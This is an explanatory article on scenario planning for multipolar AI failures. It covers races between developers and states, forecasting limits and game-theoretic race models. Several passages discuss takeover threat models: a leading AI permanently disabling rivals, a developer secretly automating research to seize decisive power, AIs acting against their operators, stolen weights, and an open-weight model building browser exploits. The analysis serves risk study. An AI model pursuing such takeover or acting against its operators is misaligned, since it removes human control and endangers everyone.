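# Scenario planning for multipolar AI failures

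## What multipolar AI failure and scenario planning are

A multipolar AI failure is a disaster caused by interactions among several AI developers, states or AI systems, often with no single culprit. Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an uncertain future by working out a few different, internally consistent futures and testing plans against all of them. AI governance researchers have applied it to multipolar failures because a world with many powerful AI projects could go wrong in several different ways, and nobody can say with confidence which.

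A small example from before the current wave of AI occurred in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. An investment firm had a program sell a large block of stock-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume. Other firms' programs bought some of the contracts and resold them within seconds, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Each program did roughly what its owner wanted, so an inspector who examined each one alone might have found little to fix. Together they caused what Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI risk, describes as a trillion-dollar "flash crash". Prices recovered most of the fall within the hour, so the lasting harm was small.

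### Multipolar and unipolar worlds

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contrasted the singleton with the multipolar scenario. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry by Raemon and Dakara in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, defines the latter as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Bostrom noted in the book that predicting what would happen in such a world also requires information about how the agents interact.

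A world is *multipolar* when several actors hold powerful AI and none can impose its will on the rest. It is *unipolar* when one actor or AI system has decisive power over all others. An *actor* is any party whose choices a scenario tracks: a developer, a state, a firm that deploys AI, or an AI system acting on its own.

Whether a world is unipolar or multipolar depends on whether it has a single effective authority at the top, not on how many agents it contains. A thousand AI companies under one effective world authority would make a unipolar world, whereas two rival states with no authority above them make a multipolar one. A singleton in Bostrom's sense could contain an enormous variety of people and organisations pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples of these problems include arms races, which are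 costly even when they never end in war, and evolutionary pressures that push a population towards outcomes its members would not have chosen. Without a singleton, such problems can go unsolved, which makes them examples of multipolar failures.

A unipolar world is not necessarily safer. If a singleton goes bad, it takes the whole civilisation with it. When a state in a divided world ruins its economy, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas come in from abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these correctives, so studying multipolar failure is not in itself an argument for concentrating power.

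The interaction can take place among states, among developers, or among AI systems already in use. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival states that can sprint towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or pause. The states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. But above a certain level of catastrophic risk, pausing becomes the best response for a state that considers only its own interests, so a race is not inevitable even in this model.

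Developers face similar pressure as they compete for customers, investment and staff. Convergence Analysis classes both corporate competition and arms races between nations as "structural" threats, in which incentives push everyone towards an outcome that is catastrophic for all.

Deployed AI systems can cause harm through their interactions with one another, as they did in 2010. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates single-agent risks from multi-agent ones, where nobody can trace the cause of harm to one agent. The two kinds of risk need different safeguards. For multi-agent risks, the paper lists maps of which agents interact, shared infrastructure for AI agents, and threat modelling of the whole system.

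The levels also affect one another. A government that fears a foreign rival may press its developers to hurry, and they may release systems before anyone has tested how those systems interact.

Multipolar failures can happen without a malicious actor or an AI that disobeys its operators. Convergence Analysis sorts the routes to an AI catastrophe into four classes: deliberate misuse, structural pressure, accidents in complex systems, and AI systems whose goals differ from those of their operators. Multipolar failures fall mostly into the structural and accidental classes. Misuse or conflicting goals can make them worse, but a planner who guards only against malicious actors and misaligned AI will miss multipolar failures.

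### What counts as a scenario

A *scenario* is a plausible and internally consistent account of how the present could turn into a particular future, not a prediction that it will. A forecaster would estimate the probability that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty before 2030. A scenario planner instead supposes that they sign, or that they refuse, and works out what could have led to that outcome and what each actor would do next.

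Scenario planning is decades older than modern AI. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn used scenarios to think through how a nuclear war might begin and escalate, a subject with no past cases to count. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causal processes and decision points. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, cites this definition.

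The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In the early 1970s its planning group wrote a set of scenarios, ranging from producer states restricting the oil supply to growth continuing without a crisis. When the oil embargo began in October 1973, Shell's leadership had already worked through such a disruption. This is a single case, and the wider evidence that scenario planning helps is mixed.

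Abdelwahed and colleagues use a simplified version of the Shell exercise to explain what makes a scenario good. (The events in it are theirs; Shell's own scenarios dealt with producer revenues and oil supply more than with war.) Two uncertain factors drive the story: whether the cartel of oil producers stays coordinated, and whether the Middle East stays at peace. Together they give four possible outcomes. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel responds with an embargo. In another the cartel falls apart, the region stays at peace and the economy grows. Planners judge such stories by five criteria:

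- A scenario is *plausible* if it can happen. It need not be likely, and planners treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. A sudden treaty between Washington and Beijing could earn a place in a set about AI even if everyone in the room doubts it.
- It is *internally consistent* if its parts can all be true together. An embargo that a divided cartel keeps in force contradicts itself. So does a story in which a developer skips safety tests for fear of a rival who is ten years behind.
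- It is *relevant* if it bears on the decision at hand, which depends on who is deciding. The price of advanced chips matters a great deal to a ministry that is considering export controls, and much less to a hospital buying a diagnostic tool.
- It is *challenging* if it goes against what the organisation expects. In 1972 the standard projection had a united cartel and a peaceful region, and both of the stories above break with it.
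- The set as a whole is *differentiated* if its members differ in structure. Fast, medium and slow versions of the same AI race would fail this test.

Plausibility is the criterion newcomers most easily misread, partly because writers on AI use the word "scenario" more loosely than planners do. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in 2025 about how AI might advance to superintelligence within a few years. Its makers meant it to be checked against events. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the pace in the story, and later raised the estimate to roughly 75%. Planners don't score their scenarios this way, because a scenario can be useful for exposing a weak plan even if the future it describes never arrives.

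### Scenarios beside forecasts

Convergence Analysis argues against relying on forecasting the most likely future and planning for it. A good forecaster starts from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, but many of the largest questions about AI concern events without precedent, such as the arrival of transformative AI.

Planners also can't simply defer to specialists. In a large survey, AI researchers gave very different answers to the same questions, and their answers changed with the wording. According to one analysis, forecasts in a 2019 tournament about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, although an earlier analysis of a different set of AI questions rated the site's forecasts more favorably.

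The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another as well as for forecasting well. Karger (2023) reported in *Forecasting existential risks* that the two groups' forecasts converged very little after months of debate, and that the gap was widest on AI. The experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI stayed far above the superforecasters', and neither group could explain why the other had not changed its estimates.

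A planner cannot use forecasters' short-term accuracy to choose whose view of catastrophe to adopt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 a 2.3% chance. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on short-run questions had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

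Forecasting has improved a great deal since then, mostly because AI systems now do it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus series in which a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark, though the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since.

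Forecasters can therefore now do well on ordinary questions with near dates, but forecasting is less reliable for the questions that a planner of multipolar failures needs to ask. Many of those are conditional, such as whether a third state's developers will catch up if two states agree to a pause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The specialists Alexander spoke to still rated them below top superforecasters on such questions. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show the effect of a policy, since whatever led the two states to agree may also hold the third one back.

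AI progress has also been hard to forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress has been overestimated. Naam used benchmarks to extrapolate the length of task that AI completes with 80% success, and the result was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times what Google found. Todd and Naam can both be right, since Todd mostly looks at benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, while Naam looks at messy research work inside companies. But a planner who relies on only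 one of these trends will be badly wrong about some part of AI progress.

Political developments may be even harder to forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical forecasts in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* had held up, while most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones had not. *AI 2027* shows a similar split. Its scenario had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. Two works are a small sample, but the behaviour of a multipolar world depends on whether laboratories merge and whether Washington and Beijing negotiate or race, and neither can be predicted from trends in computing power.

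Scenario planning does not replace forecasts. Suppose a treaty between two leading states would avert a disaster in one scenario but do nothing in another, where six states lead. Whether the treaty deserves years of diplomatic effort depends on how likely the six-state world is, and scenarios alone don't provide that probability. Convergence Analysis accepts that although an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, most will work only in some, so someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely. In its view, scenarios are useful for identifying which questions are worth forecasting.

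Two publications from 2026 suggest how to use forecasts in planning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios, and asking forecasters how their timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns governments against planning only for the most likely forecast and recommends plans that cover the range of forecasts.

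That spread is wide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, assuming it comes this century. The term here means affordable AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. A government that prepared only for 2050 would be unready for many of the futures they consider possible.

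Planners first choose which actors to track and work out how their interactions cause harm, whether through races, dealings among AI systems, or competition that slowly removes human control. They then build a small set of scenarios, write each one as a chain of moves, and play it through with people or AI models. Finally, they choose interventions based on what they learned and how far they judge the exercise can be trusted.

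## Deciding which actors to include and whether power will stay divided

Before writing any scenario, a planner has to settle the question, the client who will act on the answer, the horizon (the date or event at which the scenarios stop) and the list of actors.

If the client is the government of a mid-sized European country, "Which measures should we fund before 2030 to make a disaster among rival AI powers less likely?" is a better question than "What will happen with AI?", because the government can use the answer to make a decision. The question also sets a deadline and excludes measures that only Washington or Beijing could take. An AI company worried about the same disasters would need a different exercise, since it can delay a product but can't sign a treaty.

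In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) wrote scenarios for a similar client, asking how the AI market might develop and what European policymakers can do about it. Gahntz builds four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether AI models become interchangeable goods, and whether competing takes enormous capital. In one scenario, AI models resemble off-patent medicines, which many firms can make. In another, only the largest technology companies can keep up. These uncertainties suit a question about who captures the value of AI, but a planner worried about war between AI powers would have to start from how states behave.

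The scenario should cover enough time for the client's measures to take effect. Ending it on a calendar date is simplest, but experts' forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive span decades, so the scenario may stop before anything important happens. The alternative is to end it at an event, such as the first developer automating most of its own research, and to ask what the client could have finished if that event came in two years or in ten.

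A useful test for including an actor is whether a different choice by that actor would change the ending. The list also has to be short, because the combinations multiply quickly. If every actor has two options per turn, six actors can produce 64 combinations in a single turn, and ten can produce 1,024. Including only the United States, China and the leading AI companies keeps the list short but leaves out a good deal.

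Middle powers, meaning states with real influence but much less than the top two, can slow both of them down. For example, a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. A pause between Washington and Beijing will look more stable than it is if nobody plays a third state that doesn't pause. Leaving middle powers out of the European exercise would also exclude its client, which is one of them.

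Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. They can't take a release back. *Open-weight models*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI, lists a test from October 2026 that used security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's makers publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Scenarios that include only the leading companies leave out the people who would use such a model.

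If a scenario doesn't include the AI systems themselves as actors, every failure in it must come from a human decision. The planner then can't represent an event like the 2010 stock market flash crash, or an AI that acts against its operator.

Cloud companies are also easy to overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google. Google competes with Anthropic while also renting chips to it, so it could become a decisive actor without training a better model.

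### One winner or several

The next choice is whether the scenarios should assume that power stays divided. The main argument for a single winner is that the developer with the best AI can use it to build a better one sooner, and then repeat the process. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an example in which one project reaches human-level AI six months before its nearest rival. It needs nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15, so the leader gains a vast lead in power even though it stays only six months ahead. Concentrated computing power strengthens the argument, since automated researchers need chips to run on.

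The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft posted on the EA Forum, reduce the contest to a condition. The leading AI can permanently disable the second one if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI trails the first, and the other two terms are how long each side needs to prepare. In their example an attack takes 100 days (the unit doesn't matter), a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The attack is ready on day 100 and the defence on day 101, so one winner remains. If scarce resources make both attack and defence 50% slower, the attack takes 150 days, the defence is ready after 75 + 51 = 126, and both AIs survive.

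The first result depends on a single day, and nobody could estimate any of these quantities that precisely. The model also assumes that an attack on an unprepared AI always works, that a completed defence always holds, and that the two sides never make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore disagree with Bostrom about takeoff, the period in which an AI becomes powerful enough to attack or defend. Its length and shape don't matter in their model, where only readiness affects the outcome, but its shape determines the outcome in Bostrom's example because the leader becomes so much stronger. The disagreement depends on whether a well-prepared defender can hold out against a far more capable attacker.

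Those who expect several winners point first to how small the leads are. Players in tabletop exercises also often reach advanced AI at about the same time. A lead can also disappear if someone steals the file containing a model's weights. The thief gets the product of a long training run without repeating it, but still needs chips to use the model at scale and skill to build the next one. Rivals can catch up more slowly and with less legal risk by hiring a leader's staff or reading its papers. They can also train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, though this may break the leader's terms of use.

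State intervention could keep power divided or concentrate it. A government that fears a foreign monopoly can fund a national developer, whereas one that nationalises its own companies turns several actors into one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, lists export controls among the forces that could have either effect. They may hold a rival back or drive it to develop a more efficient AI industry of its own. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have removed one of the cheapest ways for followers to catch up.

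### The gaps in late 2026

At the top, the gaps between public models are small. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. In software engineering the order reverses, with Fable ahead by 167 to 164. By 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Fable 5.1, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. In November two newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

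The gap between open-weight and closed models can be used to convert points into time. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of 8 points, or four months. At that rate, the 2-point gap between Astra and Fable corresponds to about a month. But even a lag this short doesn't protect against quick attacks. With a 30-day lag, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition implies that any attack taking less than 30 days succeeds, even if the defence takes no time.

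The size of the open-weight lag depends on how one measures it:

- On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the best American one was 177 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The lag grows daily until the next release.
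- In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, as Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones.

The gap between leading and trailing developers is longer on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that some of the catching up comes from preparing for the public tests. The longer estimates are probably a safer guide for planners to work that no benchmark covers. Even so, ten months is shorter than the years it takes to agree on a treaty or set up a new regulator.

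Computing power is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres, finished or under construction, although the whole group holds only about 27% of the world's AI computing power.

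Use of AI chips is less lopsided than ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading American developers were using in December 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
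| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's share of the five-company total is about 28%, and its lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. The order may also change. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If capacity grew in step with spending, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around the spring of 2027.

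Most of the world's AI chips are probably doing something other than frontier work, as the title of Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* indicates. An owner or a government that redirected them could change the ranking of actors faster than anyone could by building new data centres.

Some expect much greater concentration. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The reasoning is that the two will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation. Under this forecast, power would still be divided between two companies.

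The late-2026 figures show a multipolar world with a handful of leaders, nearly all in one country. They count against the view that one developer is already far ahead of the others. They are much weaker evidence about self-reinforcing research, because they cover only public models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company whose AI had begun to speed up its own research would have good reason to keep its best model private.

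### Which world is safer

Researchers also disagree about which outcome people should want. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour a multipolar world. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs shares power, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

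The argument requires many independent AIs. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that none of 100 is aligned is below 1 in 30,000. With three AIs, which is closer to the number of leaders in late 2026, that chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The three also aren't really independent, since developers who train their models in similar ways may well make the same mistakes.

However, as a commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out, having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one is badly aligned. With three AIs, on the same assumptions, that chance is 99.9%. A divided world is therefore safer if a disaster requires a majority of actors to be hostile, but more dangerous if one actor with an engineered virus is enough. The cheap Firefox attacks make this objection from proliferation hard to dismiss.

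The Foresight Institute's essay accepts that danger but argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a single winner. Whoever controls the only powerful AI could lock in their own values permanently, and ruthless people are more likely to win a contest for that position. Rivals with nuclear weapons might also attack a project that they believe is about to take over. This is the essay's strongest point, because it applies however well-meaning the project is. The historical argument, which associates unipolar government with totalitarianism, is weaker because its cases are single countries and no government has ever ruled the world.

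The other reply is that a divided world lacks a singleton's power to solve coordination problems. Foresight answers that AI could make agreements easier to reach and verify. Personal AI agents could search for deals and negotiate them, and programs that can read one another's code could check in advance whether a partner will keep an agreement. Such checks work for simple programs, but nobody can yet determine a large AI model's intentions from its weights, so the objection stands for now.

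Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that anyone who thinks a single winner is safer can reverse their recommendations. In their model, for example, limiting every developer's chips makes a divided world more likely. Two clients who disagree about whether a divided world is safer could therefore read the same scenarios and reach opposite conclusions about that policy.

### When the world changes state

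A world can shift between being multipolar and unipolar. The Foresight essay suggests that systems often start decentralised, centralise because size is efficient, and then split up again as specialisation becomes more advantageous. It offers no data for this, but a plausible case is easy to construct.

In one possible scenario, three developers are about a month apart in AI capability. In month 0 one of them, North, hands most of its research to its own AI and stops releasing its best models, so public rankings still show a tie. By month 12 North is far ahead. Its government takes it over, breaks into the rivals' data centres and orders them to stop training, which makes the world unipolar. In month 18 a disaffected employee passes the weights to another state, which has enough chips to run them. By month 20 two states have the same AI and neither can give the other orders.

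A planner should keep at least one such transition in the set, because it shows when each measure stops working. A treaty among the three developers could help during the first year, but by month 12 two of them can no longer enforce it. Rules on who may give orders to North's AI matter most from month 12 to month 18, but someone has to write them earlier, while others still have the leverage to insist on them. A planner who wrote one multipolar and one unipolar scenario might think of both measures but overlook the deadline. Tighter security for model weights keeps a dangerous AI away from reckless groups, but in this scenario it also prolongs the monopoly.

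## Races between developers and between states

In a *race*, each actor gives up some safety for speed because the others might get ahead. A developer might test a new model for two weeks instead of two months, or move its safety researchers onto the next product. It may do this even if it would rather everyone slowed down. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, indicated in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes coordination so hard.

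### A game between two developers

A simple game with invented figures shows the basic problem. Two developers each choose to be careful or hasty. If there is no disaster, the leader gets 100 and the other gets 40. A disaster leaves both with 0.

- If both are careful, each leads half the time and disaster has a 5% chance.
- If only one is hasty, it leads 80% of the time and disaster has a 20% chance.
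- If both are hasty, each leads half the time and disaster has a 30% chance.

A developer's payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average value of its place in the race. When both developers are careful, each gets 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 66.5. A hasty developer with a careful rival gets 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40) = 70.4. The table gives the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

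| | Second is careful | Second is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| First is careful | 66.5, 66.5 | 41.6, 70.4 |
| First is hasty | 70.4, 41.6 | 49, 49 |

A developer does better by being hasty whether its rival is careful (70.4 rather than 66.5) or hasty (49 rather than 41.6), so haste is the dominant strategy. Both developers are therefore hasty, each gets 49 instead of 66.5, and the chance of disaster is six times higher, even though neither has misjudged the risk. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reduces to two conditions: each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, and all do worse when everyone defects than when everyone cooperates.

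The result depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. If second place is worth 70 instead of 40, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. Its expected value is 80.75, against 75.2 for haste, when the rival is careful, and 60.8 against 59.5 when the rival is hasty. The risks are the same as before, but a developer now has much less to gain by overtaking its rival.

When second place is worth 60, the best choice depends on the rival. Care is better against a careful rival (76 versus 73.6), but haste is better against a hasty one (56 versus 54.4). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Both developers prefer mutual care, and neither would abandon it for haste, but each has to believe that the other will be careful too. With these odds, the game is a stag hunt whenever second place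 is worth between about 52 and 66. A planner who can't estimate that value to within ten points or so may not know which of the three games the developers are playing.

### The model in "Racing to the precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built the model from which much of the later work starts. It allows any number of teams and lets each choose how much safety to give up. It has these parts:

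- There are *n* teams, all trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability, and any value between 0 and *μ* is equally likely. When *μ* is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins.
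- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits every team.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, for enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

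In the simplest case, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, so all choose the same safety level *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

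If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, weak teams take the most risk, because lower safety hurts a team only if it wins, and a weak team seldom wins. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. At maximum enmity, the second team has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions, so the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The leader runs a 10% risk of disaster with a lead of 0.9 and a 70% risk with a lead of 0.3.

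The full results are below, with *k* standing for *en* − *e* + 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or 0 if *μ* ≥ *en* |
| Only their own | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nμ*/((*n*+1)*k*), or *k*ⁿ/((*n*+1)*μ*ⁿ) if *μ* ≥ *k* |
| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n*+1)), plus (*μ*−*e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n*+1)*μ*ⁿ) if *μ* ≥ *e* |

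Setting *μ* to 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's | Know own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having more teams or more enmity between them usually makes disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing, because none of them can tell whether cutting corners would help.

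Two of these patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When both *μ* and enmity are low, public capabilities can be safer than private ones. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

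Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real developers, so the percentages have no value as estimates. The directions of the effects are more useful, though several depend on assumptions absent from later models.

### Where later models disagree

One of those assumptions is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a number they call decisiveness, *m*. A team with a net lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and over 99% if it is 50. Higher decisiveness usually means more danger, because a team can then improve its odds a lot by sacrificing a little safety. Decisiveness also changes the result about information. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering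 that the rival is far away outweighs the harm of discovering that it is close.

The finding that more competitors bring more danger has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same industry is split among more firms, resources shift from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. This can make sense if each firm expects a rival to get there anyway.

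A larger disagreement is over how bad a disaster is compared with losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with maximum enmity considers the two equally bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows a disaster to harm a state more than victory would benefit it, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. Depending on the size of that harm and the gap between the two states, the model produces one of four outcomes: both states race, both pause, they face a stag hunt in which either of these could happen, or only the laggard races. In the last outcome, which the paper calls Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a disaster and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

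This last case shows why a planner shouldn't write every scenario around a reckless leader. People in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind. But in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the relative values of victory and disaster to calculate how much risk would justify a mutual pause. Suppose winning is worth *W*, disaster −*D*, and a world in which nobody builds superintelligence 0. If the other side pauses, building it is better than pausing only when the probability of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). A government that considers disaster nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a mutual pause once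 the risk passes 10%. If it considers disaster 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A commenter objects that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning far more, which would raise the threshold.

However, in the same model, each side builds if it expects the other to build, no matter how high the risk. The model assumes that only the first superintelligence matters and that both sides are equally likely to build an unsafe one, so a state that stays out faces the same risk of disaster and gives up its chance of winning. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan similarly concludes that rational actors deploy systems too early, because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they raced and so doesn't affect their decision.

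Much therefore depends on whether one actor's restraint still makes the world safer when its rival is hasty. In the two-developer game it does, because the chance of disaster is 20% with one hasty developer and 30% with two. Care dominates when second place is worth 70 because of that difference. If one hasty developer were enough to bring the chance to 30%, a careful developer with a hasty rival would get 53.2, less than the 59.5 it could get by being hasty too.

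Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are more dangerous when the loser's AI could also cause a disaster. In their model, states cannot pause and only choose how much to spend on precautions. Because each state's precautions then protect both states, each leaves more of the work to the other. When pausing is an option, however, the risk from the loser's AI can make it the best choice regardless of what the rival does, according to the LessWrong essay.

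The models also differ on whether actors can respond to one another. Teams in "Racing to the precipice" choose once, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how close the contest is. The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* watch each other and can stop at any time, though they can't restart. Roughly, if another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 10% and carries a 4% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the annual risk exceeds the gain in profit, it wants to stop, provided its rival stops too. When each firm can immediately see what the other does, neither continues past that point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and stop too.

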